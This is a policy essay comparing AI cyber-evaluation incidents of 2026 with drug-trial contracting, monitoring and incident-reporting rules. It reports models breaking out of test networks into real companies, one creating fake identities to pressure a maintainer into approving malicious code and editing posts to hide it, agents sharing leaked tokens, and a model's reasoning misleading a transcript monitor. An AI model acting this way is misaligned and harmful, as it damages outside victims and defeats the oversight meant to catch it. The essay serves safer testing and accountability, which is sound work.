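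8. *If a fault affects equipment that several clients use, the contractor will tell all of them within a day, without identifying the client or model involved.* In August, Irregular would not tell Martin, a journalist, whether the fault had affected other clients. It may have told them privately, but they should not have to depend on its discretion. The FDA wants contract facilities that serve several owners to settle in advance what they will report to each.

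9. *The contractor will keep transcripts and network logs for three years, give the lab copies of those from its own tests, and delete nothing relevant after an incident.* The first of the Irregular incidents happened in January 2026, about six months before any became public. A contractor that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence. The logs also describe working attacks, so the parties should restrict who can open them.

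10. *After a serious breach, the lab may suspend all work on the affected equipment. Concealing an incident is grounds for ending the contract, but reporting one promptly is not, by itself.* A contractor with only a few large clients might otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing one.

The last clause will be the hardest to enforce, because a lab is unlikely to dismiss a supplier it can't replace before its next release. The clause therefore starts with a more credible step, which is to suspend one set of machines until an auditor has checked them.

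### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a certain kind of claim. In drug trials, sponsors commonly indemnify hospitals and investigators against claims that the drug or the protocol injured someone, but not against claims arising from the hospital's or investigator's negligence. Under E6(R3), the international trial guideline, the sponsor should provide such an indemnity or insurance where local law requires it. Sponsors and CROs often indemnify each other. The sponsor covers claims about the drug, and the CRO covers claims about its own mistakes, usually up to a limit.

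An indemnity is worth only as much as the company behind it can pay, so insurance matters most when that company is small. EU law requires member states to have a system for compensating injured trial participants, through insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement. US federal rules do not require sponsors to compensate participants, but for trials with more than minimal risk, they require the consent form to explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. The form can't make participants give up their right to sue for negligence.

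US rules thus protect even people who signed a consent form. The owner of a website that an AI model attacks has signed nothing, and a contract can't take rights away from someone who never agreed to it. A lab and a contractor can cap what they owe each other, but the cap doesn't limit what the website's owner can claim from either. A clause making the contractor "solely responsible" would not stop the owner from suing the lab. It would only help the lab recover the money afterwards from the contractor, which might not have enough.

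A contract can give an outsider rights, however. US law lets two parties make a promise that an intended beneficiary can enforce. The commercial contract for a cyber test could include this one:

*If the model enters anyone's systems without permission, the lab will pay their reasonable costs of investigation and repair, up to a stated limit and without proof of fault. They may enforce this promise and may still sue for other losses. The lab may recover from the contractor the share that failed containment caused, up to the limit of the contractor's insurance.*

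The lab pays first because it has more money and because victims should not have to work out whose mistake let the model reach them. The contractor still bears part of the cost, so it has a financial reason to keep the test environment closed. Based on the damage reported so far, these payments would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

A lab worried about false claims can check them against its own logs, which should show which systems the model entered. Liability insurance policies often forbid the policyholder to pay a claim or admit fault without the insurer's consent, so the lab should agree on the clause with its insurer beforehand. Both companies should also check that their policies cover a model's attacks on outsiders, since a policy written mainly for hackers attacking the policyholder may not.

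### When an outsider sues

Without such a promise, a victim in the United States would probably have to sue for negligence and show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Leaving a supposedly closed network open looks like fairly strong evidence that a contractor failed to take reasonable care. The contractor could argue that the victim's own poor security contributed to the loss, but in many states this would reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

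Making a lab pay for the contractor's mistake is harder. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, gives the general US rule. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but a client is usually not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, largely because the client doesn't control how the contractor does the job. The rule has many exceptions, two of which matter here.

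A client is liable if it was careless in choosing the contractor. Before July 2026, carelessness would have been hard to prove against Irregular's clients, because the firm already worked for leading labs and had no public record of such failures. A lab that now sends Irregular a model without checking the firm's repairs would be much easier to criticise. Audit reports could help a lab show that it took care, but they could help the claimant if the lab ignored their findings.

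A client can also be liable when the work is inherently dangerous, as demolition is, and the contractor fails to take precautions against that danger. A victim could cite Anthropic's own view that running a model without the usual safeguards is safe only with proper containment. The lab might reply that the rule does not cover a contractor's incidental carelessness, such as a demolition worker crashing a van on the way to the site. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the danger that makes these tests hazardous is that a model could reach real systems, but this would be a new application of the rule.

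The lab might be liable even if neither exception applied, because it did more than hire a contractor. It trained the model and, in Anthropic's case, wrote the prompt and ran a faulty harness. A victim can sue the lab for its own negligence in doing any of these things without relying on the rules about contractors.

The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to compensation than the choice of defendant. The Restatement's rules on contractors concern physical harm to people and property, and many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that spent a week checking its servers after a break-in might recover little of the cost, even if the defendant was plainly careless. A contractual promise to pay for investigation and repair would avoid that problem.

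### What lawyers have written about the incidents

The law has no clear answer on who is liable when an agent breaks into a company, according to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, August 2026). Lawsuits are possible, but some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). The models acted autonomously, and there is no evidence anyone designed them to hack into other networks.

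Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability would depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had. With some hesitation, he compared the companies to a tiger's owner who didn't lock the cage. The comparison fits the Irregular tests, where the network was open, better than the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. But in most US states, the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for injuries even if the lock was good, because owners of dangerous wild animals are strictly liable.

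Porcaro (2026) argues for a similar rule for advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. US courts already apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. A lab could not escape this liability by hiring a contractor, because a client that commissions an abnormally dangerous activity is generally liable for it too.

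The Irregular incidents are weak support for that position because ordinary care would probably have prevented them. The Hugging Face incident is better support, since the models used a flaw that nobody knew about. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly writes that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. Negligence is probably adequate for open networks, but it will be less adequate as more models escape from closed ones.

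Strict liability would also make testing more expensive, so a lab might test less and then unknowingly release a dangerous model. This risk is smaller if the same liability applies to harm caused by released models, because the lab would then save no money by leaving a danger undiscovered.

Even under negligence law, labs may struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a model to behave this way. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and discusses how companies should document their risk controls. A signed test description and a record of who approved the start of the test would be useful documents of this kind, though they would hurt a lab that signed them without doing the checks.

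Courts may settle some of this soon. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but Congress has passed no such law.

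No liability rule helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face at least knew that someone had broken in. Victims that had noticed nothing, like the two Anthropic reached, could not have claimed compensation until Anthropic told them.

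## Checking the test environment before a run and watching it during the run

Even when a contract requires a closed network, someone has to test the connections before each run and notice if a model gets out anyway. FDA regulations similarly require drug sponsors to monitor the conduct and progress of their trials, as Miseta (2019) notes in *New FDA Guidance Answers Questions On RBM Use*. How sponsors do this has changed a lot since the 1980s.

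### How sponsors monitor a trial

The traditional method is the site visit. A monitor, often a CRO employee, travels to a hospital and compares the figures the hospital sent to the sponsor with the patients' medical records, known as source data. If the hospital reported a blood pressure of 130 and the chart shows 150, the monitor asks the hospital to explain. Sponsors of large trials used to send monitors to every site every month or two and have them check nearly every figure.

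These visits catch copying errors but do little against invented data, because a doctor who makes up a patient can also make up a matching chart. A statistician comparing all the sites from a central office is more likely to detect invented data. A hospital whose blood pressure readings barely vary, or which reports no side effects while the others report dozens, deserves a visit even if each of its records looks fine.

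In 2011 the FDA drafted its first specific guidance on monitoring since 1988, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Draft Guidance* (2011). The final version, *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (FDA, 2013), introduced what the industry calls risk-based monitoring. The sponsor works out which errors could injure someone or spoil the main result, such as a wrong dose or an uncounted death, and concentrates on those. The FDA also urged sponsors towards central checks, according to Gaffney's *New FDA Guidance Calls for Increased Emphasis on Centralized Trial Monitoring* (2013). In 2023 the FDA added questions and answers on how to plan the monitoring, what to put in the written plan and how to pass on the findings.

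Monitors check whether a trial is following its plan, while a data monitoring committee checks whether the drug is harming people. The committee can see the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor's staff normally can't. Looking at the results repeatedly raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. If a committee looks five times and accepts a 5% risk each time, the overall risk is about 14%. Committees therefore use stopping rules that the trial's designers fix in advance. One common rule ends a trial early for benefit only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times.

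Committees usually act on weaker evidence when a drug seems harmful. In 1989, the committee for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended dropping two heart-rhythm drugs that doctors were already prescribing, because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo.

### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

Nobody meant the models in the Irregular tests to reach the internet. In AISI's own test in July 2026, however, staff had switched on internet access, as they normally did for cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they did this so the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

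To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that several cases came close to success and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

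The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another lab's agent left in public view. A monitor that reads each run separately could miss these interactions, much as a visit to one hospital in a drug trial can miss a pattern that only shows up across several.

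On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The alert depended on luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and ordinary web traffic might not have attracted attention.

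AISI gives several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope, though agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. The prompt listed the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but according to OpenAI it did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

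AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but its cyber ranges, where models without their usual filters practised attacking networks, had the least restricted connection. Under risk-based monitoring, the ranges would have had the tightest controls.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it reported that it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify any request for internet access during a test. These changes allowed AISI to resume most of its testing, though it describes the work so far as a first phase.

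### Whether tests need the internet

The main argument for a live connection is that a sealed test may underestimate the model. Real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords, and a lab that tests a model without that access may release one that is more dangerous than its score indicates. In a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that a benchmark has to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

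Technology firms have kept dangerous software in isolated test environments for a generation so that it can't hurt bystanders, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason to keep doing so. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". If so, connected tests should be monitored better, but this doesn't show that a particular test needs a connection.

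The strength of the case depends on what the connection is for. AISI's agents needed tools, which testers can install beforehand or provide by copying a software library into the test environment. A list of approved websites would be a weaker solution, because it would almost certainly include GitHub, where Mythos 5 attacked the project. Testers would also have to stop the agent from using the connection to post, create accounts or send messages.

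Some tests can't be done with copies. To test whether a model can find an organisation's exposed systems by searching the web, the lab has to give it something like the web. A simulated internet is much safer, but its results are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Irregular tests, every severely harmful run involved a model that had correctly concluded that the infrastructure or the people were fake.

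In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows it is in a simulation.

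A sensible policy would be to test almost everything offline and use live connections only for the few questions that testers can't answer with a copy or a simulation. Live tests need the strongest monitoring, and a person should watch them throughout.

### Checks before the first run

A check that the network is closed should cover every machine and every password or key the model could find, not just the machine where the model starts. In the Irregular test, Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its thirtieth action, using credentials it found inside the exercise. A tester who hadn't used those credentials might have found no way out. Testers should try numerical addresses as well as website names, because a network can fail to look up names and still carry traffic.

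Anthropic asks its partners to run an escape rehearsal. The model first reads the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The rehearsal takes place offline, ideally inside another sandbox, so that a model that gets out is still contained. In the real test, the keys to the model's own connection should stay outside the environment.

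The rehearsal has to be long. If a model escapes once in 1,000 runs, a rehearsal of ten runs has only a 1% chance of including an escape, but a test with thousands of runs will probably include one. Even a long rehearsal can't rule out the kind of flaw that OpenAI's models exploited to escape a closed environment. Ordinary errors are common too. When Anthropic searched its own recent tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

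The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and intelligence agency, recommends threat modelling in its guidance *Securing AI testing environments*. Testers work out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. The agency also recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. A token that expired after an hour would have been much less useful to the next agent that found it.

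Somebody should confirm that a task can be solved by carrying out the intended solution with the same prompt and the same version of the environment that the model will get. This would probably have exposed AISI's faulty prompts. The check isn't possible for the hardest ranges, where the builders have built in no route and nobody knows of a solution. In those tests, the model needs a working way to give up and a limit on how long it can try.

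A task can also become impossible halfway through, as happened in two of the Irregular incidents when the target went down. A simple program could contact each target every minute and pause the run if one stops responding. This would need almost no resources and would catch the problem before the model looks for something else to attack.

Checking a fictional name takes more than searching for an identical domain. The search should include close variants, because the real company in the Opus 4.7 runs had a name nearly identical to the fictional one. It should also cover software package names, because of what Mythos 5 did with an unregistered one. Domains ending in ".example" or ".test" are safe because nobody can register them, but they make it obvious that the company is fictional. For a realistic name, the contractor can buy the domain, which also stops anyone else from taking it later.

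The scope should be an instruction that covers what the model may do as well as where. AISI's prompt shows why, since it named networks but left out how to use the internet. A better version might read:

*Attack only the machines listed below. Do not create accounts, contact people or publish anything outside the exercise. If a target stops responding or you cannot continue within these limits, use the exit command.*

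The model may stop following even a good instruction during a long run. The scope reminder that Anthropic inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript weakened after a single turn, when the model stopped only 55% of the time. The harness could repeat the reminder after every action, but Anthropic did not test whether repetition keeps working or the model learns to ignore it. The Australian guidance is right to warn against relying solely on prompts.

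### Watching the run

In a closed test, the best alarm is probably the simplest one, a network rule that detects any attempt to contact an outside address. No machine in the test has any reason to do this, so an attempt means that the model is probing the boundary or that somebody has set up the network wrongly. Nobody has to interpret what the model is thinking to use this rule.

Monitors that read the transcript are more flexible, but a model's reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic tested existing monitors on three of the four incidents to see what they would have caught. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks each proposed action and can block it. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

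| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of actions. But removing the reasoning would have made it harder to catch the research model, whose actions looked like an ordinary exercise. Labs should probably run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and respond to an alarm from either.

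The filters on Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents, but they are no use in these tests. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done much, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it runs. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, which is encouraging, but the company built it after learning what those incidents looked like.

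Even a good monitor mostly raises false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and the monitor catches 95% of bad runs but flags 1% of good ones. In a million runs, 100 go wrong and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 good runs, so only about 1% of its alerts are right.

A batch of 5,000 runs would produce about 50 alerts, which a small team could read in a day or so. The danger is that reviewers who have seen 100 false alarms in a row will dismiss the next alert without checking it. Anthropic has seen something like this in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty exercises as false positives.

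The same monitor's alerts would be right far more often in a test like AISI's. With 10 bad runs in 122, about 90% of the alerts would be correct. A team should therefore treat an alert from a connected test of a new model as probably real.

A monitor that checks every action also needs a much lower error rate than one that judges whole runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will almost certainly stop any run of 1,000 actions. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of such runs, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 100,000.

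In monitoring, speed matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI's goal of alerting its safety teams within 30 minutes would have been too slow for the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run. That model came across the real company at about action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. If this one, with roughly 2,070 actions, fell within that range, the 25 actions in between took about 7 to 25 minutes. Mythos 5 took many hours to publish its package, which would have left plenty of time for a person to step in.

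### Stopping automatically

A drug trial's data monitoring committee can take days to decide what to advise, but an AI test needs a stopping rule that software carries out at once, with people deciding only whether to restart.

Stopping by mistake also does less harm in an AI test than in a drug trial. A drug trial that ends on a false signal can deprive patients of a good treatment, and the sponsor may never be able to repeat it. If software wrongly ends an AI test, the lab loses some computing time and runs the test again. Labs can therefore stop on much weaker evidence. In the 5,000-run batch, stopping at every alert would mean repeating about 50 runs.

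Automatic stops can distort the result, because the runs that trigger them are likely to include some of the model's most determined attacks. If testers count these runs as failures, the model will look less capable than it is. If they leave them out, the score will cover only the runs that didn't trigger a stop. Testers should report stopped runs separately and say how far the model got in each.

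To stop a run, the system should end the model's session, cut the network, revoke the credentials and preserve the machine as evidence. Under the Australian guidance, operators should test their emergency shutdown in advance. This is good advice, because in one incident the model's own exit command did not work.

Some effects of an agent's actions remain online after its machine is shut down. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, and Mythos 5's package in the Irregular test could have kept infecting computers if the registry had not removed it. Blocking such an action is therefore much more useful than stopping the run a minute later.

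### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's earlier practice of reviewing a sample of transcripts works for problems that affect many runs. In AISI's test, a random sample of 12 of the 122 transcripts would have had about a two in three chance of including a bad one.

Random sampling works badly for rare problems, such as the six harmful runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's July search. Assuming reviewers recognise every bad run they read, a 1% sample gives them about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). A 10% sample raises this to 47%, and reaching 95% would take about 39% of the transcripts, or roughly 55,000. Human reviewers can't read that many, so a program has to scan every run and people should read what it flags.

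Anthropic's July search still missed a January incident involving the early Opus 4.6. The search was meant to cover every cyber test in which Claude could have reached the internet, but Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose what it had found and relied on an AI agent, which missed a whole set of these tests, including the one with the incident. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

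The next search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search provides much better evidence than the July one, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could test the search better by having another team hide realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. A list of every test environment and its connections would help even more, because nobody would have to guess which transcripts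 to include.

Testers also need a very long record of clean runs to show that incidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without an incident. If one run goes wrong, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Irregular's tests of a single new model may well not include that many runs.

The count of clean runs also has to start again with each new model. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, though both had the same kind of challenge and the same open connection. AISI could not have predicted Mythos 5's behavior from an older model's clean runs, even thousands of them.

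## Reporting an incident: who tells whom, and how soon

If a model enters someone else's system during a test, the owner needs to be told, even if the run has been stopped. Other labs whose tests run on the same machines need to be told too. In US drug trials, regulations specify who must report problems, to whom and by when.

### The reporting chain in a drug trial

Suppose a participant in a trial of a cholesterol drug goes into hospital with a failing liver. Section 312.64, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, requires the investigator to tell the sponsor immediately. The rule covers every serious adverse event, including deaths, hospital stays and lasting disability. The investigator gives an opinion on whether the drug could be the cause, but has to report the event either way.

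The sponsor then decides whether it must tell the FDA. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (section 312.32) requires it to report a serious and unexpected event if some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. One case of liver injury can be enough, because such injuries are uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. If an event often happens to patients like those in the trial even without the drug, the sponsor may need to show that it is more frequent among those taking it. An event is unexpected if the investigator brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug, omits it or mentions only a milder form. For example, liver necrosis is unexpected if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes.

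The sponsor must notify the FDA and every investigator to whom it supplies the drug within 15 calendar days of deciding that information about a reaction qualifies for reporting. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also notify the FDA within 7 days of first receiving the information. For example, if news of such a reaction arrives on 1 June and the sponsor decides on 4 June that it qualifies, it must notify the FDA by 8 June and the investigators by 19 June.

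An FDA web page also counts the 15 days from first receipt. The regulation is binding, and it gives more time to a sponsor that is slow to decide whether an event must be reported, since it requires only that the sponsor review safety information "promptly". A sponsor that counts from receipt will meet both deadlines.

The investigator's report often goes first to a CRO. If the sponsor has transferred the reporting duty in writing, the CRO must meet the deadlines itself. If the CRO only collects the reports, section 312.32 does not specify whether the 7 days start when the report reaches the CRO or the sponsor. Counting from the CRO's receipt is safer, because otherwise a sponsor could gain time by hiring a slow contractor. Contracts commonly give the CRO about a day to forward the report.

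Two other parts of section 312.32 would be useful in AI testing. Sponsors can report before they finish investigating, because they must send follow-up information as it becomes available. They ordinarily don't file these reports for outcomes the trial is designed to measure, such as deaths in a trial that compares death rates. A cyber test needs the same exception for break-ins at the fictional company, which the testers are measuring, but not for break-ins at real companies.

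### How the news travelled in 2026

The dates below come mainly from statements by Anthropic and OpenAI and from reporting by Martin and Constantin. The last column measures time from the day Anthropic identified its first three incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside machine | – |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic would report in July | – |
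| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | – |
| Early July | Meta's model breaks into an outside website | – |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and stops all its cyber tests | – |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | 0 |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three victims, though it reaches only two | 3 |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | 5 |
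| 30 July | Anthropic makes its first public statement | 6 |
| 4 August | OpenAI makes its public statement | 11 |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its case | 14 at most |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account | About 21 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a fourth incident, the one from January | 47 |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case | 56 |

In a drug trial, the investigator, who sees the patient, reports an incident to the sponsor. In this case the client told the contractor, Irregular, even though Irregular had built the environment and could see every lab's runs. Irregular then told its other clients.

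Once Anthropic knew, it sent private notices faster than drug rules would require. It knew on Friday 24 July and notified two of the three victims on Monday, three days later. OpenAI heard within five days. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third victim when it made its public statement on 30 July. But its models had taken working credentials from some of these companies, and a company in that position would want a call on the Friday night.

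The long delays were in detecting the incidents. Anthropic discovered the April incidents 12 to 16 weeks after they happened, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until August. Slow detection is not limited to tests by outside contractors. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company detected it only in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay.

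Whether Anthropic would have met a drug-style deadline therefore depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the lab decides that something reportable has happened, as the 15-day clock does, Anthropic was early. If it starts when the lab first receives the information, Anthropic was arguably more than six months late with the January incident, because it had the transcript all along. A clock that starts only when someone reads the transcript gives a lab a reason not to read it, though it may seem harsh to say that a lab has "received" an event in one of 141,006 transcripts. A better rule would set a separate deadline for reviewing transcripts, such as one week after each run. A careful review of the January run could have exposed the open network before any of the later incidents.

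### Who else needed to know

A drug sponsor has to warn every investigator who is using the drug, not only the one whose patient fell ill. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to warn every outside organisation testing the same model. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July and learned on 24 July that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. On 25 July, AISI began its own test of the model with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's account mentions no warning to other testers.

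A warning might have mattered, because AISI had judged an open connection acceptable on the basis of earlier models. But the drug rule's fifteen-day deadline, counted from 24 July, would have fallen on 8 August, 11 days after AISI shut down its runs. AI testing can use the drug rule's list of recipients but needs a deadline of hours.

AISI was not especially quick to pass on its own news either, since it took six days to tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol.

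The public statements are harder to compare with drug rules, which require reports to the FDA and investigators, not to the public. Google's 56 days would not have breached a rule like the 15-day one if the people who needed to act already knew. The drug system can keep reports private because the FDA receives them from all sponsors and can spot a pattern. Nobody has that role in AI testing, so labs learn from one another's announcements.

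The Irregular incidents were discovered because OpenAI spoke publicly about an earlier breach. Hugging Face disclosed that breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. This prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. Anthropic found the open network and told Irregular, which told OpenAI. If OpenAI had dealt with Hugging Face privately, models might still be running in the faulty environment.

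### Irregular's decision to wait for its clients

Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. But Google did not comment publicly until about five weeks later. In September, Irregular confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July, as Constantin reported, so it seems to have known about Google's case when it published its account. The post that mentions "all relevant customers" also says that the timing let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures, which is more accurate. Still, anyone who read the first statement in August would reasonably have assumed that only three labs were involved.

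Irregular had some reasons to wait. It probably owed its clients confidentiality, and a lab is better placed than a contractor to explain what its own model did. The most serious reason is that an early announcement could have drawn attackers to a victim that had not yet repaired its systems, but Irregular says it had fixed the fault before 30 July and had made sure the affected parties were notified.

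After that, Irregular could have said that the fault had affected four clients without naming them. Journalists might have guessed that the fourth was Google, since few companies build such models, but this would have embarrassed Google without endangering anyone. A contractor that always lets its clients speak first must either wait for the slowest of them or publish an incomplete account, as Irregular did.

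### What US state laws require of labs

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but that probably doesn't cover incidents in tests run by outside contractors. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

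Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face incident against the fourth, which has three elements.

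The first is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to finish their test with stolen answers. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this requirement, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

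Lastly, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they consider the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the laws were written to address. Since an incident must meet all three elements, they conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

The case that these laws required reporting the Irregular incidents is even weaker. The models went through a connection that was already open, and the published accounts do not describe any attempt to deceive the labs. The incidents probably do not meet the first element, so the four labs apparently did not have to report them under these laws.

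Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached a similar conclusion about another episode involving OpenAI's agents. He told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI was then preparing its own framework for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. Johnston thinks voluntary disclosure has limits and would prefer broader laws.

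The laws also put the steps in the wrong order, because a lab has to establish whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that makes the model, before the lab knows whether it has to report. Answering these questions can take months. It took Anthropic until September to withdraw its view that its models had behaved reasonably. Drug rules largely avoid this problem because the investigator reports every serious event first. The sponsor considers the cause afterwards, and needs only some evidence, not proof, that the drug was responsible.

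Arnold and Llerena would require labs to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. A rule this broad could produce too many trivial reports, but they answer that labs could send a short notice first and the details later, or report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate. They would also allow relaxed timelines for many incidents like the Hugging Face breach. That seems reasonable for a government trying to understand a trend, but victims need to be told much sooner, under a separate deadline.

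### What the EU requires

European law has a lower threshold for reporting than the American state laws. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can involve harm to property or fundamental rights as well as to people. It isn't clear that a few hundred rows of stolen data would qualify.

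The code of practice, which labs can sign to show they comply with the Act, adds fixed deadlines. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta declined.

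If the Irregular incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, Anthropic's report would have been due on 29 July and OpenAI's on 3 August, in each case the day before the company's public statement. Neither company mentioned a report to the AI Office in its statement. The labs could argue that the breaches were too small to count, or that the duty does not extend to a model they had not yet released in Europe.

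### Whether a contractor has any duty of its own

None of these laws requires a testing contractor to report anything, because they apply to companies that develop or provide models. Irregular could have reported voluntarily in California, which must also accept reports from the public.

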